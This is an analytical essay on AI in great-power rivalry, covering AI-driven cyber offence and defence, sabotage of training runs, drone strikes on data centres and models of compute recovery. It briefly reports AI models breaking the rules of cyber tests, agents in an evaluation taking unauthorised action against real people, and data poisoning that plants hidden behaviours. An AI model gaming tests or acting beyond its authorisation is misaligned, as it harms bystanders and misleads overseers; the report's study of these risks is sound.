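In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) objects to speaking of a single balance for all of cyberspace and instead compares both sides' benefits and costs in a specific operation. She attributes attackers' seemingly natural advantage mostly to their simpler goals and their victims' poor management. A well-run organisation has complete access to its own systems, while an attacker has only a limited number of ways in. Attackers lose much of their advantage when they want to cause precise physical damage. In *Cult of the Cyber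 Offensive*, Smythe similarly distinguishes spying or brief disruption from attacks that degrade a system, where the required skills favour the defender.

Slayton finds that skilled labour is the main cost for both attackers and defenders. AI could make this labour much cheaper, so her cost estimates may not hold if one side has a large lead in AI. The way organisations manage their systems will probably change more slowly. An AI may write a patch in minutes, but someone still has to check that it breaks nothing else, and a power station has to find a time to install it. Some industrial computers stay in service for decades, sometimes after their manufacturers have closed.

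Suppose American AI finds a flaw eight months before Chinese AI does, and each country needs three months to patch its important systems. If the United States keeps the flaw secret, Chinese systems remain open to attack for 11 months. Meanwhile, the United States can finish patching its own systems five months before China finds the flaw. The follower is exposed for

lag + patching time,

and the leader is exposed for

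patching time − lag,

or not at all if the result is negative. If patching takes each country 12 months, even the leader is exposed for four. A lead gives no protection to systems that nobody ever patches.

The two countries also use much of the same software. When an American company fixes a flaw in a browser or an operating system, Chinese users get the fix too, as soon as they update. The US government could keep such flaws secret, but American hospitals and banks would then stay vulnerable, which is one of Slayton's objections to stockpiling flaws. It could quietly patch only its military systems, but leaving the rest of the country exposed would be risky if it expected cyber retaliation.

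### What defenders gained by going first

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar AI. This programme, Project Glasswing, is a rare practical test of how much defenders gain from a head start.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its head start well. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that one new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found any of them. In all of April it fixed 423 security flaws, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, called such defects "finite"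 and said defenders could finally find them all.

If Holley is right, browsers are approaching the stage at which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to benefit. But Irregular reports that several months later, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in the engine of a common but unnamed browser. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protections for the test, so this flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control in ordinary use. Still, each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones could not, and the supply may seem finite only because of the current model's limits.

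Progress outside Mozilla is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

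Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws across 113 software projects in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more entries than that, so VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings were genuine. The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic has disclosed, so 202 out of 10,000 is not the share that defenders have fixed. But Anthropic evidently also sees a problem with getting flaws fixed, since it now plans to shift its support towards fixing them and getting patches installed.

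Mozilla can update its product on users' computers over the internet, but many systems in a country's infrastructure are harder to update. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which organised weekly sessions to scan government code with frontier AI, warned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. AISI did find real flaws when it spent two weeks using AI to examine its own research platform, including one that it says would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A head start clearly helps defenders who act on it, but none of these figures measures how much harder defenders have made attacks.

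### What AI attackers could do in 2026

AISI's main test of a complete attack is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The AI starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Ten attempts are too few to measure its reliability precisely, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

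A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. UK AISI and CAISI report that by August 2026 the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Kimi K3, which a Chinese company released in July, averaged 17 but finished the attack once, which no model AISI tested had done before April. The testers had disabled the safeguards on the American models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

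AISI measures the speed of progress on a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If a follower stays 12 months behind, the leader can complete tasks about three times as long as the follower can at the slower rate, and about six times as long at the faster one, with the same 80 per cent success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster one.

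These estimates have become less precise as the models have improved. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure its limit. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes models comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

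Cheating can make models look more capable in cyber tests than they would be in a real attack. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study broke the rules of its cyber tests, in about 8 to 14 per cent of runs. A real attacker could use any shortcut that worked, but a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the test itself would be useless against a real network.

Irregular's September tests of GPT-6 Astra are more realistic in one respect, because they use current software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the hardest ones, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both statements may be true, since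 "well-protected" is a looser description than "fully hardened". A great power's most important military networks should be among the hardest targets, so Irregular's negative result is more relevant here, at least for now.

Another of Irregular's results matters more for secret attacks, because it shows that better AI does not automatically make an attacker stealthier. The average success rate on isolated tasks in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent between the two models, but on tasks that involved evading detection it rose only from 51 to 52 per cent.

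### Networks with active defenders

The Last Ones simulation has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The simulation was also designed to have a path to victory. AISI has said that it is building ranges with active defences, but it had announced no results from one on its blog by late October 2026. *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of simulations from a Chinese-led safety laboratory, partly fills the gap.

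The laboratory, Nuwa, describes itself only as "Eastern-rooted", so "Chinese-led" is an inference from its name and backers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that frontier systems could sometimes alter their malicious code to get past a computer's defences.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested defence more directly. The researchers let an AI attack several simulated networks, first unopposed and then against an AI defender that strengthened the network, watched for intrusions and responded to them. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved between 41 and 100 per cent of its goals without a defender and between zero and 55 per cent with one. In a military intelligence scenario, it captured all 16 computers when unopposed and none against the defender. In a company network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the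 number of captured computers by 45 per cent. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, which have a commercial interest in such results.

They also tested a smaller, weaker model as the defender, which is close to the situation of a state whose AI is behind. Although almost useless as an attacker, this model defended some networks as well as the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus had, but failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 computers, as many as it had with no defender. Inferior AI may therefore be good enough to defend a simple, well-prepared network but still fail badly where the defender has to improvise.

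*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and other RAND researchers, 2026) treats the contest between cyber offence and cyber defence as one of four that AI could change. It recommends that the US military use AI in ways that draw on strengths such as cyber resilience. Resilience is the ability to keep working after an intrusion, so it is useful whether AI ends up favouring attackers or defenders.

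### Stuxnet

The best-known case of physical sabotage by cyberattack is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Slayton attributes it to the United States and Israel. The worm used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe mention, to reach the equipment that controlled the plant's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. Outside analysts usually estimate that Iran lost about a thousand of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

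Slayton estimates that the operation delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. She also thinks it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. Their greatest expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges, they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers pass on much of this kind of knowledge in person without storing it on a computer. Better AI could reconstruct some of it from physics and stolen documents, but probably not all.

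High cost would not necessarily deter a great power. Slayton points out that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far more than they spent on attacking or defending it. The short delay is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to win by sabotage. The damage had to look like ordinary breakdowns for the worm to stay hidden, which limited how much it could destroy at once. Covert sabotage like this can slow a rival, but the more damage it does, the sooner the victim will look for a cause.

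### Sabotaging a rival's training runs

An AI training run may be an easier target than a centrifuge. It consists largely of software and data, so an intruder could learn most of what they need to know from the computers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues list covert operations that degrade training runs among the ways states could sabotage one another's AI projects.

How much time the victim loses depends mainly on how long the sabotage goes unnoticed. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. If they notice a problem after a week, they lose about a week, plus the time they need to find the cause. If they notice only at the end of a three-month run, they may lose all three months.

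A subtler saboteur would make training slightly less effective without ruining it. At the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimate for AI software, a developer would make up for a 5 per cent loss of effective computing power in about two weeks and a 20 per cent loss in about two months. A loss of half would take six months to make up, but it would be hard to miss, because developers often predict a large run's performance from smaller runs and would investigate a serious shortfall. Large runs also suffer from ordinary faults, which make sabotage somewhat harder to detect.

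Hidden defects might be harder to notice than slow progress. Someone who tampers with training data may be able to plant a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests this may be easier than researchers had believed. Such a defect could make the model fail later, or force its owners to spend months checking whether they can trust it, even though it would not delay the model itself.

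In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could stop a determined project, since developers can move training to other sites. A commenter on the article, who appears to have co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, replies that automated AI research would probably take months to produce a breakthrough, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. The commenter also suggests that stealing a model's weights is sabotage in a sense, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

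The two positions are closer than they look. Sabotage that delays a rival by two or three months could matter a lot to a follower trying to stay within reach, or to a leader trying to turn an eight-month lead into ten or eleven. But it would have to succeed repeatedly to produce a lead of years, and each attempt the rival discovered would make the next one harder.

### Why a single decisive blow is hard to deliver

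A cyber weapon works against a particular configuration of software, settings and staff habits. The attacker can practise on a copy of the target but can't be sure the copy is accurate, and a trial on the real target may reveal the attack. Once defenders have seen the weapon, they can study it and patch the flaws it uses, whereas an enemy that has watched a missile test still has to find a way to stop the missile.

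The attacker also has to gain access in advance and then keep it. Suppose that routine updates and security checks create a 5 per cent chance each month that the attacker loses access to any given site. If it needs 20 sites and the losses are independent, its chance of still having access to all of them is 36 per cent after one month and 0.2 per cent after six. It can try to get back in, but every attempt risks discovery. If the attacker relies on AI agents, they may also act too early or against the wrong target. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

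Much better AI could reduce these uncertainties. It could build more accurate copies of the target from stolen information, practise the attack thousands of times and change the plan when something went wrong. It could also find spare routes into each site. If the attacker has one route into each site, with an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance of disabling all 20 sites is about 1 per cent. With three such routes into each site, all independent, it rises to about 85 per cent. These abilities are the strongest reason to take a cyber first strike by a superintelligence seriously.

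The routes would have to be independent, though, and a defender who disconnects a site may close all three at once. Even a superintelligence would have to infer what it could not observe, such as a backup system that the defender has never connected to a network. It might give the attacker's leaders a precise estimate of the chance of success, but they could not test that estimate on the real target without starting the attack.

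## Physical attacks on data centres

Bombing a data centre avoids several problems that make cyberattacks uncertain. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's network, can check the building's position by satellite, and causes damage that a software patch can't repair. But the victim knows about the attack at once and can usually work out who did it. Saboteurs on the ground may be able to break equipment while leaving some doubt about who sent them.

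### Why large sites are exposed

Training one AI model can take more than 100,000 chips, and a single training run could soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city, according to *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs cooling on the same scale. If the power or cooling fails, even undamaged chips have to stop.

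Sites of this size are hard to hide and impossible to move. One of the largest planned is Stargate UAE, a campus in the United Arab Emirates backed by OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies. It would cover ten square miles and have an expected capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

The number of sites an attacker would have to hit depends on how concentrated a country's compute is. The Modern War Institute article describes a possible future in which much of the economy relies on "a few dozen" very large campuses. China may have spread its compute more widely. Strider (2025), an American intelligence company, cites a Chinese research institute that counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced across all regions of China by mid-2024. Some of those may never open, and many are probably small.

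A count of sites also doesn't show how the chips are distributed among them. With 250 sites, an attacker would have to disable 125 to remove half the country's compute if the sites were equally large, but only ten if the ten largest held half of it.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

The only wartime test so far came when Iran struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. On 1 March AWS reported that "objects" had hit a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. The fire service then shut off the outside power and the generators, according to 404 Media. A day later AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes the company's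 list of the damage, which included structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another. A region's zones all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, which is far enough apart to survive a local fire or power cut but not a drone campaign against the whole country. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and that the extra traffic strained the remaining UAE zone. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, customers who had prepared for the loss of one zone found that their backup plans no longer worked.

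*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. The National (2026) reported that AWS acknowledged effects on government bodies too. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the US military. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its work.

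AWS told customers to restore their data from copies in other regions and to direct traffic away from the damaged sites. It suggested moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Customers were responsible for keeping a copy in another region, and those who had one could carry on elsewhere, with some delay and expense.

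AWS at first expected repairs to take at least a day. On 15 September, six and a half months later, it announced that it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised its Bahrain customers an update in early 2027.

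The first strikes may not have caused all of this. AWS listed one affected zone in Bahrain in March, but by September the damage extended across several, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reported a further disruption there later in March. A company also has little reason to hurry expensive equipment back into a war zone. Six months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government could repair a site it urgently needed.

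The drone strikes show that physical damage can last much longer than a software failure. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud network disrupted much of the internet for about 15 hours, according to Halverson. The strikes disrupted only one part of the world, but some of the damage had still not been repaired by the end of the summer.

### How AI training sites differ from the cloud

A large training run is much harder to move to another data centre than most cloud customers' programs, which can run on almost any spare server. The run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Few other sites have that many suitable chips, and their owners are already using them. A developer could move the run to another of its own sites, but would have to interrupt the work already under way there.

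Data loss, the worst outcome for some AWS customers, is easier to avoid in training. If the developer keeps a saved copy of the model in another city, a strike should set training back by only hours or days of work. The lost computing capacity would take longer to restore.

According to *Data Center Warfare*, running a finished model needs about half as much power as training, and operators can send requests to whichever sites still work. A state that lost its largest training site could therefore keep using its existing AI, including for military planning and cyber defence, though work on its next model would slow. It could also move chips from commercial users to training. To deprive a rival of AI altogether, an attacker would have to destroy far more than the few sites where the rival trains its best models.

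Iran also had an easier task than an attacker would have against the United States or China, because it struck small countries nearby. The largest American and Chinese data centres are mostly on home territory, often far inland, and the Modern War Institute article suggests that this protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

### The claim that $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site

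Saboteurs might be able to disable a data centre without missiles. Harris and Harris (2025) claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They removed the details of the attack from the public version.

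The Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists for the whole report, but the evidence for this claim is much thinner. In November 2024 they toured one AI data centre with former special-forces operators, one of whom estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000, provided the attacker already had the necessary parts. The Harrises asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." Nobody tested either estimate. Perrigo adds in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers had heard of a real attack on a component at a similar site, which would have shut that site down for months if it had succeeded.

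The price of $20,000 to $30,000 probably leaves out most of what a foreign government would have to spend. It would need to recruit people, get them close to the site and learn which equipment mattered. Intelligence was the greatest expense in the Stuxnet operation. But even if the true cost were a thousand times higher, the attack would still cost far less than its target.

The long repair time is easier to believe. Many important components are on back order for years, and Chinese companies make a large share of them. The Harrises expect deliveries from China to slow without explanation as competition over AI intensifies. They concede that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for American sites.

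Comparing $30,000 with $2 billion exaggerates the damage, though, because the attack would leave most of the site intact. If a $2 billion site loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for six to 12 months costs $200 million to $400 million, plus repairs.

The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A $2 billion site is 0.3 per cent of that. To disable half of one year's investment, saboteurs would have to succeed at nearly 170 such sites before the first attacks put guards everywhere on alert. Cheap sabotage could delay a project that depends on one or two sites, but it is a much less promising way to disable a great power's compute.

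### What defenders can do

One operator told the Harrises that inexpensive additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack he had in mind. Data centres already have guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to keep out intruders, and stronger protection may be hard to add to existing sites. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because no one could bring them up to the necessary standard.

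Spare parts could greatly shorten the outage after an attack. If a full set of critical spares cost 1 per cent of a $2 billion site, or $20 million, and prevented a loss of $200 million, it would pay for itself once the chance of such an attack exceeded 10 per cent. For a loss of $400 million, the threshold would be 5 per cent. A government that feared losing a race would buy the spares even if an attack were much less likely. But manufacturers already have years of orders for the same parts, so every set in storage delays a new data centre somewhere else.

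Spreading compute across more sites makes each one less valuable and gives an attacker more targets to hit. It also requires more land, more grid connections and fast links between the sites. By Sytsma's figures, even the fastest data centre build takes 15 months, so a state could not wait for a crisis and would have to start before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

Air defence works best when combined with dispersal. The table shows how many missiles an attacker would need for a 90 per cent chance of success, assuming that one hit disables a site and that the defence's chance of stopping each missile is independent of the others.

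| Share of missiles the defence stops | Missiles needed to disable one site | Missiles needed to disable all of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 160 |
| 70% | 7 | 300 |
| 90% | 22 | 1,000 |

Disabling all 20 sites takes at least 40 times as many missiles as disabling one, because the attacker has to be nearly certain of success at each. If the attacker can accept some sites surviving, it needs far fewer. The table also does not account for the fact that real defences would run out of interceptors.

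The attacker could probably afford the missiles. At an assumed price of $2 million each, 1,000 missiles cost $2 billion, while 20 sites of the kind the Harrises visited are worth $40 billion. How much the defender must spend depends on the attacker's goal. If destroying one site is enough, the attacker can fire every missile at it, while the defender has to protect all 20 and so may spend many times as much. An attacker that must destroy every site loses this advantage. The two sides then spend about the same if interceptors cost as much as missiles and the defender fires one at each missile.

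Defense.info argues that the "logical next step" is to apply the thinking behind Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, to AI data centres, but that the Defense Department has not yet done so. Since the Iranian strikes, the UAE has been considering spreading Stargate UAE across the country, putting some of the buildings underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing drone and missile interceptors, according to a Reuters report cited by BolNews.

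Burying a data centre would protect its chips better than its ability to operate, because some of its power and cooling equipment has to stay connected to the surface. But if the chips survive an attack, the owner has to replace only the power and cooling equipment, which is likely to be quicker than finding 100,000 new chips.

An attack therefore costs less than its target in every case considered here, but defence is still worth paying for. One per cent of the $670 billion that American companies are spending this year would give each of 100 sites a security budget of $67 million. That could stop a lot of cheap sabotage, but not a determined missile attack by a great power, against which a large site's main protection is the attacker's fear of the consequences. The Harrises accept that perfect security is impossible. They want to make sites hard enough to attack that anyone who succeeds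 will reveal who they are, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate.

### The debate over striking Chinese data centres

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers a physical attack on data centres as an option for the United States. The report assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent, but does not predict that it will arrive. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* wrongly presents this assumption as a belief that AGI is inevitable.

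Most of the report's recommendations do not involve force. Jacob Stokes, the lead author and a former White House official, wants the US government to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, track the inputs that AGI would require, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends a scenario exercise for officials to work out when and how they might keep China from building AGI.

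The more aggressive options begin with sabotage, either by infiltrating a site or by cyberattack. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, Stokes says cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His reason, according to *Съветник на Обама* on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, is that states already half accept such attacks as normal practice below the threshold of war. Bombing is the last option on his list. He says conventional munitions would be sufficient, but calls bombing the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation, and warns that it would "cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. Dir.bg objects that he does not examine how China would probably respond.

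Stokes has in mind a China that is ahead or about to pull ahead, so the state that strikes would be the one losing the race. Physical attack could therefore help a follower take away a rival's lead, as well as help a leader exploit its own. The follower would also have less AI of its own to lose.

Such a strike would be preventive, meaning it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later when the rival was not about to attack. It would have to come late enough for the danger to seem real and early enough to make a difference. CNAS acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case nobody would know when to strike. It also argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would first have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. If that is right, a president would be risking war with a nuclear power to prevent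 an advantage that might take years to appear or never appear.

The Chinese press concentrated on the proposed bombing. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called talk of armed attacks on civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that ideas from CNAS, which has close links to government, could become official policy. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The news site Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) called the proposal utterly reckless. It accused CNAS of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and so of pushing technological competition towards a hot war.

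Both articles make CNAS seem more eager for war than it is, since the exercise was meant to study intervention, not propose it. But Chinese planners have to prepare for what the United States might do, and they now have a published American list of options that ends with bombing. That gives them a reason to disperse and bury their data centres, which would make bombing less likely to work.

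## How fast lost computing power can be replaced

Destroying data centres helps an attacker only until the victim replaces the lost computing power. The time this takes depends more on how fast the victim was already receiving new chips than on how much the attacker destroys.

### A simple model

Suppose a state has a stock of compute S, which has been doubling every year. An attack destroys a fraction f of it, but factories, suppliers and builders carry on as planned. Without the attack, the state would have had S × 2^t after t years. Because the new chips still arrive, it has

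S × (2^t − f).

If a stock of computing power that was doubling every year loses a fraction f, and additions continue as planned, it regains its old level after t years, where 2^t = 1 + f. For a loss of half, 2^t = 1.5, so t = 0.58 years, or about seven months. For other growth rates, the yearly growth factor replaces the 2.

| Share of compute lost | Stock triples each year | Stock doubles each year | Stock grows by 50% a year | Stock grows by 25% a year |
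|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months | 17 months | 32 months |
| 95% | 7 months | 12 months | 20 months | 36 months |

A state that doubles its stock of chips in a year adds as many in that year as it had at the start, so it could replace even a total loss in 12 months. Destroying 95 per cent of the chips instead of half would nearly double the damage but delay recovery by less than five more months.

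In the model, the loss is assumed not to slow the purchase of new chips. A company that loses half its data centres also loses revenue and may buy fewer chips, but a government at war would probably pay for them.

When the victim regains its old level of computing power, it has still lost ground to the attacker. If the attacker's stock also doubles every year, it grows by half in those seven months, leaving the victim with only two-thirds of its old strength relative to the attacker. That share rises to 75 per cent after one year, 88 per cent after two and 94 per cent after three. The victim is five months behind its original schedule after one year and just over two months behind after two.

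### American and Chinese supply

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies worldwide had bought computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. That total had tripled in a year, and spending plans suggested it would grow two- to threefold in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of this compute, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. That is at least 14 million H100-equivalents compared with about one million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad, so these ownership figures don't show where the chips are. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent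 in other countries.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 are legal imports, 452,000 are smuggled and 904,000 come from Chinese chip companies. The remaining million or so are in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, but its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million includes ChinaTalk's figure.

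ChinaTalk's numbers imply that the stock of computing power inside China grew by a factor of roughly two to three a year in 2024 and 2025, about as fast as the world's. But much of that growth came from abroad, including 312,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers brought in during 2025. A state willing to bomb Chinese data centres would surely also try to stop chips from reaching China. If it succeeded, China would have to rely on its own chip companies, which made about 450,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2024 and 2025.

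| Share of compute lost | United States, if its stock grows two- to threefold a year | China, with its own chips and smuggled ones | China, with its own chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4–7 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 6–10 months | 23 months | 39 months |
| 95% | 7–12 months | 27 months | 46 months |

The Chinese columns start from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China and hold supply constant. If Chinese companies doubled their output to 900,000 a year, the times in the last column would halve.

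China may struggle to replace lost computing power quickly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If Nvidia's output doubled between the two years, Huawei's would not grow at all. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that they work. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that with no American chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. Allowing China to buy a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chips would greatly shrink that advantage. How quickly China could recover from an attack therefore depends partly on American export policy in the years before it.

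The United States could also take longer than estimated to replace lost computing power. Companies are now spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, but Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing so fast after 2026. If growth in computing power fell to 50 per cent a year, the United States would need a year to replace a loss of half.

### What limits the supply of chips

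An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and packaging that joins the two, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips a state can make. A state with processors for a million chips but memory for 300,000 can finish only 300,000.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, and does much of the packaging. The strait between Taiwan and mainland China is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The short American replacement times in the table therefore depend on factories that China could blockade or bomb. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but far too few to replace its Taiwanese output.

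China's main difficulty is making the chips. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and yields fewer working chips. Anthropic points out that China also cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough for AI. Some of Huawei's chips have contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even the figure of 450,000 a year may overstate what China could make alone.

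Software is a further obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Developers can train on these chips at extra cost when they have no others. After an attack, a Chinese laboratory might therefore regain its nominal computing power some time before it could use it as effectively as before.

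In the United States, electricity may be scarcer than chips. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) finds that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and that supply chains for critical electrical equipment are vulnerable. Transformers, which lower grid voltage to a level data centres can use, might take years to replace after an attack. China has abundant cheap energy and makes much of this equipment itself, so it would probably restore power faster.

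Lost computing power becomes easier to replace as chips improve. An older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, projected that the average new chip would improve by 35 per cent a year. At that rate, a state that lost 1,000 two-year-old chips could replace their computing power with about 550 new ones, which would also need fewer buildings. But China benefits less if export controls keep it from buying or making the best chips.

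### If the attacker hits the factories too

If only a share s of the planned new chips arrives after the attack, the victim regains its old level when

2^t = 1 + f ÷ s.

The table assumes that the stock of computing power had been doubling every year before the attack. In the last column, supply stops completely for two and a half years, then resumes at the rate it had reached before the attack. Two and a half years is the shortest time companies take to build a chip factory, according to Sytsma's figures.

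| Share of compute lost | All planned chips arrive | Half arrive | A quarter arrive | None arrive for 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 12 months | 19 months | 37 months |
| 80% | 10 months | 17 months | 25 months | 40 months |
| 95% | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 42 months |

An attacker who wants a long delay should therefore focus more on factories than on data centres. Once half the chips are gone, stopping production for 30 months adds 30 months to the recovery, while destroying nearly all the remaining chips adds less than five months.

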